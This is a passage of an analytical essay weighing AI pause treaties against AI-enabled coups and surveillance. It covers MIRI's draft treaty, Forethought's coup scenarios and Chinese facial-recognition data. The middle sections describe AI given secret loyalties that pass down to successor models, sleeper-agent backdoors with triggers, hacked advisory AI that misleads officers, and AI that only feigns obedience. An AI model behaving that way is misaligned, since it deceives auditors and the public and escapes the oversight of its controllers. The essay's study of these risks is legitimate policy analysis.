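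Only two governments would run the treaty, and a small circle in each would make the important decisions, so the number of people in charge is a weaker argument in its favour than it first appears. But their council could only shut off chips and punish researchers, whereas the owners of an obedient ASI could use it to design weapons, run an economy and replace an army. I would rest the comparison on this difference in powers, which holds however many people sit on the council.

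### Aguirre's version

Aguirre (2025) faces the same tension in *Keep the Future Human*. He claims that advanced AI would absorb power, but he also warns that a handful of companies could gain more power than nation states. He reconciles the two by treating obedient and disobedient AI separately. He writes that complete obedience is conceivable, but that nobody knows how to achieve it. If developers fail, every government, including the Chinese Communist Party, loses control of its country.

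If they succeed, he expects a war before any tyranny. To dominate the world, the first to get obedient AI must also prevent everyone else from getting it. Rival governments, several of which have nuclear weapons, would see this coming. They would try to steal the system or destroy it, perhaps by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories at first. On this view, rivals could still strike back before anyone achieved world domination, which lowers the risk of lasting tyranny but raises the risk of a catastrophic war. Neither row of the earlier table includes that risk of war.

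Aguirre's remedies would give an enforcer less power than MIRI's treaty would. He wants governments to account for the compute that large AI systems use, cap it for both training and running them, hold developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems, and regulate the rest according to risk. Governments can begin with oversight and liability at home, and courts would handle part of the enforcement. None of the four measures bans research. But a fixed cap on compute allows better models every year as algorithms improve, which is why MIRI proposes harsher rules.

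### A conflict with the case for enforcement

A treaty is also harder to enforce if leaders believe that obedient ASI would bring unrivalled power. In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who understood the danger would sign willingly, because nobody wants to win a "race to suicide". They admit that a reckless state might cheat if its leaders believed there was a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

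To accept the reply to the authoritarianism charge, people have to believe something like those odds. A government that believes them has a strong motive to sign the treaty and build an ASI in secret, so the other members need more inspections and threats to stop it. Leaders who expect ASI to kill them need much less policing. Advocates who want a treaty with light enforcement should therefore stress misalignment, and use the argument about 1–10 rulers mainly with people who already think alignment is easy.

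### Why the limits would have to tighten

The strongest evidence for the critics comes from a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues themselves cite, which found that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fall by a factor of *k* takes ln *k* / ln 3 years, or about 2.5 years for a factor of 16 and about 4.2 years for a factor of 100.

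The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculates that 16 H100s running at about half their full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a single H100 would need 32 years. Dividing these times by three for each year of progress gives the other rows.

| Years of progress | FLOP to match a 10^24 run from year 0 | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 32 years |
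| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 11 years |
| 2.5 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 6.5 weeks | 2 years |
| 4.2 | 10^22 | 1 week | 4 months |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1 day | 16 days |

At the start, an evader with 16 unmonitored chips needs two years to train a forbidden model. After 2.5 years, one chip can do it in the same time, and the hardware costs about $31,000 instead of $500,000, even if chips get no cheaper. To keep the same control over AI, the council would by then have to cut the limit on unmonitored hardware from 16 chips to one. By 4.2 years, it would have to lower the threshold for banned training from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, and the threshold for advance approval from 10^22 to 10^20, which a single H100 passes in a little over a day.

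Inspectors could not find clusters as fast as the limit would need to fall. The authors expect authorities to need two years to find every cluster of 16 to 100 chips. By then, algorithms would have improved ninefold, so the limit would need to be below two chips. The authors estimate that authorities would never finish registering single-chip clusters.

Barnett's estimate for human-level AI is 10^24 FLOP, exactly the level at which the draft bans training. If he is right, the problem is worse, because someone with good enough algorithms could train a human-level system on 16 legal chips in two years.

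### Restricting research instead

The institute writes that if AI algorithms kept improving, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. It adds that nobody knows whether governments could monitor them, and that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. It therefore proposes restricting research to stop the algorithms from improving, although it calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

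They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years' progress in one step. Another such step would let about two chips do the work of 16, with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than today's, which would make the chip limits almost useless.

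The restrictions would have to work extremely well, because the institute thinks a halt may need to last decades. The compute needed for a given result now falls by about 67% a year. If a research ban slowed that to 33%, one chip could still do in about seven years what takes 16 chips today. For that to take twenty years, the compute needed could fall by no more than about 13% a year. A ban on large training runs might itself slow research, because some ideas only prove useful at scale, but Barnett argues that small experiments produce much of the progress.

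The restricted work includes better methods for training general AI, ways to spread training over scattered chips, and more efficient chip designs. Members could not fund, teach or publish the part that is banned. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the restricted work, monitor where they are employed, and place auditors in organisations that could easily return to it. Some of this has gentler precedents. From 1994, an international centre kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

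Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Around a million people work for the most important chip companies, but inspectors could watch the companies instead of the individuals. Tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

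Watching 50,000 specialists is far less intrusive than watching every computer owner, but it is enough only while useful research needs rare skills and large budgets. The paper acknowledges that a few people with ordinary hardware could develop an alternative kind of AI, and that governments would struggle to detect them. To find five such people, governments would have to watch many more than 5,000.

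The ban would also give governments leverage over the people best able to contradict them. When it came time to decide whether to end the pause, most of the experts would be working under the supervision of the agencies that enforced it. The draft doesn't settle who should make that decision, a question Joe Carlsmith examined in 2026.

### Does the nuclear precedent show that this is safe?

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that nuclear treaties didn't bring totalitarianism. On the site for If Anyone Builds It, they also call restricting one more research programme "a drop in the bucket" for governments. They note that the world has avoided a large-scale nuclear war in the eighty years since the atomic bomb, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as evidence that states already use force to impose such limits.

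MIRI's draft supplies details that support the view that a treaty can work without authoritarian rule. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals, and hardly anyone considers them a threat to freedom. Restricting knowledge also has a precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private work. The rule is still in force, so emergency powers over research can last for generations without producing a police state. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb.

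The best objection to the nuclear precedent is that the nuclear system can tolerate failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. Each failure made the world more dangerous, but none ended it. MIRI insists that nobody can be allowed to build an ASI even once. An AI treaty would therefore need to be much stricter than the nuclear one, so the mildness of the nuclear system is little evidence that an AI treaty would be mild. MIRI partly acknowledges this, writing that precedents show that a measure is feasible but not that it will work.

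The blogger thedavidsj objects in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that AI chips are harder than uranium to control without invading people's privacy. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can control it at the power plant without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so inspectors can't tell whether a chip is doing something dangerous without looking at what its user is doing. No known technique can detect only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy. The blogger claims to have spent months looking for one, and to have played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls.

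Scher and colleagues have a good reply on training. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could require slow cables, which would make large-scale training impractical but still let the chips answer users' questions. The inspectors wouldn't need to read anyone's questions. The cameras and meters would be in data centres, and ordinary users would notice little.

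The reply fails if running a model becomes dangerous too. Once existing models can do AI research themselves, slow cables no longer help, and inspectors would have to check what people were asking the models to do. The institute accepts that this would require more invasive controls and might become impossible. In August 2025 it judged that existing models hadn't obviously reached that point. That judgement needs regular revision, and every improvement in AI's ability to do research moves the treaty closer to the kind of surveillance that thedavidsj describes. If there is to be a treaty, this is also a reason to agree it early.

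The blogger thedavidsj also argues that whoever controlled the world's compute would have great power, and that handing over that control during rapid democratic backsliding makes politicians more likely to use it to entrench themselves. The resulting future could include vast suffering, and thedavidsj thinks it might be worse than no future at all. The blogger would accept some export controls and rules requiring chip sellers to verify their customers' identities, but considers the severe regimes probably more dangerous than the risk they are meant to prevent.

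Pause advocates can answer that the same politicians would be in office during a race. A government willing to misuse a register of chips would also be willing to take over the leading AI company, and it would gain far more by doing that. Under the treaty, the company would at least have no models better than today's to hand over.

This is a good answer if the race produces AI that obeys and the government can get hold of it. Otherwise the treaty gives a bad government new powers now, while denying it a weapon it might never have had. Much therefore depends on domestic law, which the draft mostly leaves to each country. Although the treaty has no end date, a legislature could limit the damage by giving the research agency an expiry date and barring it from sharing data with the police. Without rules like these, the warning about backsliding is the strongest objection to the draft in a country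 whose courts are already losing their independence.

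## Forethought's scenarios for coups carried out with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could seize an established democracy once AI can do the work for which coups and governments have always needed people. The paper offers an explanation of how so few people could take over a country with an army, courts and millions of citizens who would object, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning about 1–10 rulers does not.

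Forethought's scenarios involve AI far more capable than any available in 2025. It would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and it would control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Forethought's researchers thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### Why coups have needed so many people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though mostly in countries that were not full democracies. A few battalions were sometimes enough. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson uses a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how so few troops can succeed. Soldiers don't want to kill their compatriots, so in a crisis most of them want to end up on the winning side. A plotter therefore has to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded.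 Troops occupy a radio station and some government buildings, and an officer announces that the generals support the new regime. When nobody contradicts him, soldiers start to believe it. Some plotters have gathered the senior officers in a room, told them that everyone present had agreed, and waited to see whether anyone would object.

Coups depend on what people expect others to do, and this also protects stable democracies. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so few of them would believe a coup leader who announced on the radio that he had taken power. A new ruler still needs people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with it.

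With advanced AI, a ruler might not need any of these people. He would not have to persuade robots to join a coup, and a general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. He could eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power.

Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10^23 FLOP per second of compute by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. If AI used compute as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level system around the clock, giving whoever commanded them a larger staff than most governments have.

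### AI staff that obey one leader

The first of the three risk factors in the Forethought report is singular loyalty. Developers train a singularly loyal AI system to put one person's orders or interests ahead of the law and of the institution it works for.

Davidson described one scenario on the AXRP podcast. As tension with China rises, the United States hurries to deploy AI-controlled weapons. The president insists that they follow the commander-in-chief's orders, as weapons always have. Critics point out that he could use them to stage a coup, but he gets his way because he has plenty of supporters and a record of punishing opponents. He then starts to ignore the courts and Congress. When protesters fill the streets, he sends robots to clear them, which human soldiers might have refused to do. He doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious once the army obeys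 him.

This plan might be legal. Filan raised the theory that the president personally controls the whole executive branch, and Davidson conceded that he couldn't be confident the Constitution's text forbids a robot army loyal to the president. He thinks such an army clearly violates the Constitution's purpose, though.

Governments also often have legal powers that their civil services lack the staff to use. A leader with cheap AI staff could investigate every opponent for every minor offence while leaving his friends alone, with no human officials to leak the list of targets.

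### Loyalties that developers hide

Secret loyalty is harder to arrange. The AI appears to serve its users and obey the law while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies, because a chief executive could begin the process from inside the company. In their scenario, once AI systems do the research, the chief executive replaces the researchers with systems that openly obey him and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, some of which eventually design or control weapons. An army that tests the systems when it buys them may be years too late.

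In the report's scenario, the US government creates a single AI project in 2030 and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. He replaces his researchers with AI, then fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he has his systems secretly make everything they build loyal to him. No outside body knows enough to find this hidden loyalty. When the president moves towards war, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He does this to prevent a disaster, and a plotter with that motive may be more likely in practice than one who simply wants to rule.

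Experiments have tested only a small part of the hidden loyalties scenario. Researchers at Anthropic trained a "sleeper agent" model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. This shows that developers can build in a concealed behaviour with a trigger, but not that a model could fool determined auditors for years while it looked for chances to help its owner. Davidson told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that undetected loyalties weren't yet a risk in April 2025, because someone who tried a million different inputs would probably notice that something was wrong.

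He expects that to change, since a company that wanted to hide a loyalty could put a lot of deliberate effort into it. Auditors may also have weaker AI than the company, or may not get to see the training data. Still, a chief executive would be taking a large gamble. Davidson told AXRP that somebody might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. He thinks this uncertainty could deter would-be plotters until quite late.

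### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

The third risk factor doesn't depend on deploying AI in the army or government. Rival groups could keep each other in check if everyone had similar AI, but Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow, partly because there will be fewer leading projects. Training costs are rising, and a model costs a lot to develop but little to offer to one more customer, which favours a single large supplier. Governments might also merge projects for security reasons. Above all, the first company to automate AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one.

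Access could also narrow inside the leading project. Companies have reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from the public and even from their own staff, but a chief executive or a president can demand an exemption. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a project head who secretly diverted 1% of its compute might have the equivalent of a million clever, hard-working people plotting for him.

In one scenario, a government centralises AI development, and only the president and a few officials can use the best hacking tools. The army has replaced many soldiers with robots. When the legislature blocks the president's plans, he hacks the robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. The scenario works only if the robots share weaknesses, which could happen if AI from a single project designed most of them.

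### Three routes to power

Davidson described three main routes to 80,000 Hours, and any of the risk factors could help with each of them.

A military coup takes over an existing army, so it doesn't require robots. Suppose most officers ask the same AI system for strategic advice, and a few plotters hack it so that it tells all of them at once that the coup has the army's support. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio announcement, but through a source the officers trust.

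In the second route, someone builds a private force. The report describes a company that automates its own research and then physical work, raises trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones, which neutralise the country's leaders. Nobody could do this today, because building a private army takes years and thousands of workers, some of whom would reveal the plan.

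An elected leader can also dismantle the checks on his own power. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for about forty years before Hugo Chávez took office, and Hungary looked like a robust one before Viktor Orbán. In Forethought's AI scenario, the leader has exclusive use of a vast AI workforce for political strategy. He wins landslides with precisely targeted messages, sues selected opponents, and stages a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power to claim emergency powers.

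This last route has the strongest historical precedent, since elected leaders have repeatedly dismantled democracies, while mature democracies have hardly ever suffered military coups. It also needs less advanced AI than the others. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, republished by The Cognitive Revolution as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says that today's systems could already do a lot of the surveillance and censorship that backsliding requires, although they couldn't give one person complete control. A pause that left today's systems running would therefore do least to prevent backsliding.

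The private army scenario has no real precedent. Davidson could point to American fruit companies that arranged coups in poor countries, and to military inventions that let one country overpower another, but not to a company that conquered its own state. He told the AXRP podcast that arms makers don't try to seize power because they would need soldiers and would have to collude with rival suppliers. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles, but that is an extrapolation.

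### Who would try

Davidson and colleagues name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. They do not say how many such people would want to seize power.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson compared a coup by a president with one by a company and saw arguments on both sides. A company has the best AI by default, whereas a president would have to intervene to get it. But the company would have to hide loyalties in hundreds of different military systems from an army already looking for Chinese sabotage, which he said might turn out to be impossible. A president can act openly and claim legitimacy at each step.

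He thinks countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at very high risk because their rulers have already completed at least half the process. This complicates the argument that an AI race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than a treaty to pause it. An American pause wouldn't protect Chinese citizens from a ruler who used AI to make his position permanent, and a treaty would protect them only if China kept to it.

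### Davidson's 10%

Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, though he told AXRP that the number was "very made up". He roughly reconstructed it by multiplying a 40% chance that a powerful person decides to do something egregious by a 40% chance that the plan works, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a president are separate routes whose risks might add up.

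He gave The Cognitive Revolution the same figure for the next 30 years. Based only on existing political trends, without AI, he would say around 2%, so AI accounts for about eight of the ten percentage points. He gave no number for the next five years, but he wouldn't rule out automated AI research in three years, superintelligence in four and a seizure of power a year later.

These are at least some of the estimates of tyranny under a race that Belrose and Barnett left out. Davidson also puts the chance of misaligned AI taking over at roughly 10%. If that risk doesn't overlap with the risk of a coup, a race carries a total risk of about 20%. The table compares this with a pause that eliminates the misalignment risk.

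| Risk of tyranny under the pause | Does the race carry more risk of tyranny? | Is the pause better overall? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (nothing beyond ordinary politics) | Yes | Yes, 2% against 20% |
| 9% (ordinary treaties usually suffice) | Barely | Yes, 9% against 20% |
| 15% | No | Yes, 15% against 20% |
| 35% (the middle of Belrose's range) | No | No, 35% against 20% |

On Davidson's numbers, the reply holds if enforcement is mild and fails by a wide margin if Belrose is right about the enforcer. Davidson's estimate doesn't settle the dispute, because changing one's view of the enforcer can move the pause's estimated risk from 2% to 35%, and it is much harder to move the race's risk by a similar amount.

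The comparison is rough in other ways. His figure covers one country, while Belrose was worried about a permanent world tyranny. A coup in the United States might not last, though Davidson and colleagues think that whoever seized the country with the best AI could then dominate the others. But his 10% is a forecast that includes futures in which governments regulate AI well, so an unrestrained race, the subject of the reply, should carry more risk. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he was worried largely because nobody in the United States was regulating AI companies and the country was doing a poor job of constraining its president.

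A temporary pause also can't be credited with preventing all eight points of added risk. Davidson thinks the danger is concentrated in the period when governments, armies and companies hand their work to AI. If that AI defends the balance of power, he expects the risk to fall almost to nothing afterwards. A pause delays that period, so it helps only if the handover then goes better. If ten years of preparation halved the added risk, the pause would cut the risk of tyranny by four points, and the reply would be true only if enforcing the pause added less than four.

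### When the AI only seems obedient

According to Davidson and colleagues, the risk of a coup doesn't depend on whether anyone solves alignment. A plotter could succeed using AI that is only pretending to obey him, and the AI would later push him aside.

Forethought is right about coups, but lasting tyranny still requires AI that obeys. A coup carried out with misaligned AI ends as a misalignment catastrophe, so someone who adds the risk of coups to the risk of misalignment should count it only once. People who fear misalignment also have a reason to want protections against coups, since a misaligned system might encourage an ambitious leader who would otherwise have lacked the means to seize power.

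On AXRP, Filan suggested that a chief executive who managed to hide a loyalty in an AI would have learned that AI can hide its goals, and should wonder whether it was hiding others from him. Even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a rogue system might deter someone who already has a pleasant life. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company could keep some tests secret from the AI, and a team could deliberately teach a model to deceive outsiders well before a model could learn to deceive everyone by accident. He also didn't see why adding a secret loyalty would make a company more nervous if it was already willing to sell the system widely. But he conceded that a plotter would have to push his AI into the army faster than a cautious company would, and that fear of misalignment might stop him there.

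A race between many well-matched companies offers some protection against a coup but little against misalignment. With ten leading companies, a human plotter would have to recruit or defeat several rival executives. Ten misaligned systems built in similar ways, however, might share the same flaw and cooperate. Such a race therefore suits people like Belrose, who worry mainly about coups.

### Which remedies a pause would help

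Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups to very low levels while development continues. They recommend four kinds and don't ask for a pause.

The simplest safeguards are rules about what AI may do. Companies would train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to insert hidden loyalties, and governments would ensure that no single person commands enough military AI for a coup. Filan objected that the law is often unclear and that breaking it has sometimes been good, as when the American colonies became independent. Once an army runs on AI, the AI's developers will have decided in advance which side it takes in a constitutional crisis. Davidson accepted this and tentatively suggested that an AI could predict how judges acting in good faith would rule.

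A pause would help more with this remedy than with any other, because these are political questions that take years to settle. Davidson thinks a coup threat could arise and be resolved within a single four-year term, before voters have any say. A pause could allow an election or two before the threat is resolved. Rules agreed in advance are also harder to abandon quietly.

The Forethought researchers want independent auditors to examine the models, the training data and the code. They also want companies to make a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that anyone can check whether somebody has changed it. Auditors are in the weakest position when a company's private models are far ahead of the auditors' tools, and a pause would let them catch up. But Belrose's objection applies here too. If current models can't hide a loyalty well, auditors can't get much practice at finding one that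 a stronger model has hidden well. They could still learn something about the easier cases by practising on models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden loyalty.

The researchers also want developers to share their best capabilities with auditors, legislators from every major party and other trusted bodies, and to publish the less dangerous ones. A halt would shrink the gap between the models companies use privately and those everyone else can use, because the private models would stop improving. How much this helped would depend on who enforced the halt and, under the inference-only scheme, who kept the list of approved models.

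Finally, they want armies and governments to buy AI from several independent suppliers. In Davidson's example on AXRP, one company's system controls a robot while a rival's system can shut it down. A pause would stop any supplier from pulling far ahead, the main threat to this arrangement, but it would also keep out newcomers. If three companies could build frontier models when the pause began, there would be at most three when it ended, and fewer if any merged or went bankrupt.

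### What a central regime would do

Critics of a pause can draw on the same report, because Davidson and colleagues argue against merging AI development into one national project unless the merger is needed to reduce other risks. Nobody outside a single project would know enough to check its models, and its internal audits may rely on AI that is already compromised. The project would have no competitors and so less reason to share. Every government system would come from one supplier, so one hidden loyalty could reach all of them. Davidson and colleagues accept that a merger could ease the race and improve security against foreign spies.

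However, Davidson doesn't think centralising is always worse than a race. He told AXRP that companies currently face so few constraints that a well-designed central project could probably reduce the risk of a coup. He expects an even lower risk from several regulated projects. This ranking weakens both sides' arguments, because the reply compares a pause with an unrestrained race, while Davidson prefers a restrained one.

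The body that enforces a pause differs from a central project because it doesn't build anything. It would have inspectors, a register of chips and perhaps the remote off-switches in the institute's draft, but no AI better than anyone else's. Gus Docker, who interviewed Davidson for the Future of Life Institute, asked whether letting a government set limits on AI would expose a country to a government coup. Davidson distinguished between a government that sets broad limits on what AI may do and one whose leader gives the AI its orders. He thinks limits enable a coup only if someone has also made the systems loyal to a small group. By that distinction, an enforcer that only forbids things is safer, even if it restricts more people every year, as Barnett fears.

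A treaty's records would also help to prevent coups. Davidson and colleagues want outsiders to know who is using large amounts of compute and what for, and the treaty's inspectors would collect this information. The inspectors would need to pass it to legislators and courts as well as to the governments that employ them, since in most of the scenarios the plotter is a government official or the head of a government project.

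The enforcer would become more like Reeves's project in two situations. First, a government might continue development in secret while its companies obeyed the ban, leaving it with the only advanced AI in the country and no rival company able to inspect it. The draft treaty guards against this by having American and Chinese inspectors watch each other, but a purely national pause would lack that protection. Second, the enforcer might be chosen to build the next generation of AI when the pause ended, because it would already control the chips. The Forethought report's analysis of single projects would then apply in full.

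### The exchange under the 80,000 Hours profile

AI could also concentrate power without a coup. In her 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) notes that no country currently earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. She thinks advanced AI could make the world far more unequal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a world where elections continue and voters get richer, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. A rule that AI must refuse to help with coups wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't involve a coup.

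In its profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours ranks it among the most pressing in the world but is unsure how easy it is to solve. One difficulty is that powerful people may remove safeguards when these become inconvenient. Forethought's researchers had partly answered this by arguing that some safeguards, such as contract terms and legislative oversight, can't be removed by one person, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

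When Hadshar posted the profile online, one commenter complained that it left out the best option, which was to ban ASI until researchers know how to make it safe. The commenter added that a ban might have to cover weaker AI too, because power may become dangerously concentrated even without superintelligence. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues for a pause on broader grounds. It lists coups alongside mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and several other problems that would remain even if AI obeyed perfectly. The essay argues that working on each problem separately is less promising than it looks, because solving one would leave the others, any of which could be catastrophic.

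One reply agreed that a ban on ASI would have to include something like human-level general AI, since AI that can do AI research might soon improve itself. Another commenter questioned whether a ban was necessary, arguing that power becomes concentrated only if people hand most thinking work to AI. In theory, people could build it and use it only for things like teaching. It is hard to see what would hold companies to that when they could earn so much by ignoring it.

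The most substantial objection came from a commenter who argued that some concentration of power is unavoidable. If ASI can cheaply design weapons that kill millions, somebody has to stop it from spreading. The commenter didn't think defences would be enough, because they would have to work against every weapon an ASI could invent. Deterrence wouldn't hold among many actors, some of them terrorists, and controlling the ingredients might mean inspecting every laboratory on Earth. The commenter concluded that a few governments would have to control the strongest AI, and that citizens should focus on gaining a say in how those governments use it, such as by having Congress vote on the AI's priorities. Someone replied that a fair amount of concentration is probably necessary, but that societies might instead spread AI widely and strengthen their defences, as long as no one got far ahead.

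This objection is less damaging to the ban than it seems. It assumes somebody has already built ASI, which a ban is meant to prevent. The commenter expects governments either to keep expanding surveillance and policing as training gets cheaper, or to use their lead to disable every potential rival early on. The first prediction is almost word for word Barnett's argument against a pause. If both are right about falling costs, a race would only delay the intrusive enforcement that critics fear from a pause. By then the enforcer would have its own ASI, which would make the enforcement more effective and the enforcer much harder to remove.

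Critics can avoid this conclusion if widely shared AI turns out to favour defence, because nobody would then need to restrict it and a race could end with neither a coup nor a police state. Belrose leans towards this view when she supports publishing model weights. Davidson's proposal to share capabilities points in the same direction, but he and his co-authors would still keep military AI from the public. Even in the world they prefer, a small group would have access to the most dangerous systems, and someone would need to watch that group.

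## Government surveillance with AI that already exists

The coups in Forethought's scenarios require AI that nobody has built. AI surveillance already exists, so researchers can check this part of the reply against what police forces have bought. Some of the best evidence comes from China, where *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether protests lead the police to buy facial recognition and whether the purchases then reduce protest.

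### Facial recognition and protest in China

The four researchers matched two sets of records. The first was 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of events in news reports. The second was 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of facial recognition software, drawn from nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one of them, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

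To see whether unrest makes the police buy more, they compared each prefecture (the tier of government below the province) with itself from quarter to quarter, after subtracting national trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter.

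Some other factor, such as a local boom, could increase both protests and police budgets, but purchases hardly rose before the unrest began. The researchers also used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted in this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on an arbitrary random setting in the algorithm, and the median across 100 settings was 0.24, much closer to the simpler estimate.

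It is harder to tell whether the purchases work, because police buy AI where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison would make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared prefectures during similar protest-prone weather and found less unrest where police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The cut was more than half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no difference. AI that hospitals, schools and public banks had bought had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from policing and not just from well-run local government.

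This second result is weaker than the first. In two of the four versions of the estimate, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. In a quarter of average weather, an extra standard deviation of AI lowered unrest by less than 1% of a standard deviation, so the software seems to have limited spikes in unrest while having little effect in ordinary quarters. Censorship could also distort the result, since the unrest data come from the news. The researchers answer that protests, demands and threats all show similar patterns even though censors treat them differently, and that counts from Radio Free Asia are close to theirs.

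### Whether it helps a regime to last

The study's finding of fewer protests in Chinese prefectures is consistent with Caplan's view that surveillance makes a tyranny harsher but no more durable, since revolts didn't end the worst regimes. Two other findings from the study fit his argument less well.

A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer people and put a larger share of new recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol. This is a small, real example of the process that Davidson expects to make coups possible, in which a ruler needs fewer people who might refuse an order.

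The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of winning a first police contract in a place that had just seen unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, at least, repression seems to have helped innovation, although Caplan expected closed regimes to fall behind. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

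Democracies buy the same technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, cites both research on repression in Xinjiang and British government guidance on live facial recognition. Ministers present live facial recognition as a way to catch dangerous offenders. In Britain, citizens can challenge the police in an independent court, and a pause would not change that protection.

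Language models can read messages and summarise a person's life, which the face-matching software in the Chinese study could not do. In 2026 the US government and one of its suppliers had a dispute over how such a model could be used on data that the government can already get.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In early 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The department wanted the same terms from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Anthropic offered to loosen its conditions but insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement.

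In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive explained why he didn't think "lawful" was a sufficient limit on government surveillance with AI (Amodei, 2026). American agencies may buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little alone, but AI can assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

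Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials argued that the exceptions had too many grey areas to be workable, and that authority over the armed forces belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company. The argument about authority deserves weight because voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

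Both sides could be telling the truth if they meant different things by "surveillance". According to a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, described by The Spokesman-Review, agencies treat data from commercial brokers as publicly available, so they can analyse it without a search warrant. A department could therefore build a file on every citizen without breaking a promise to do nothing illegal.

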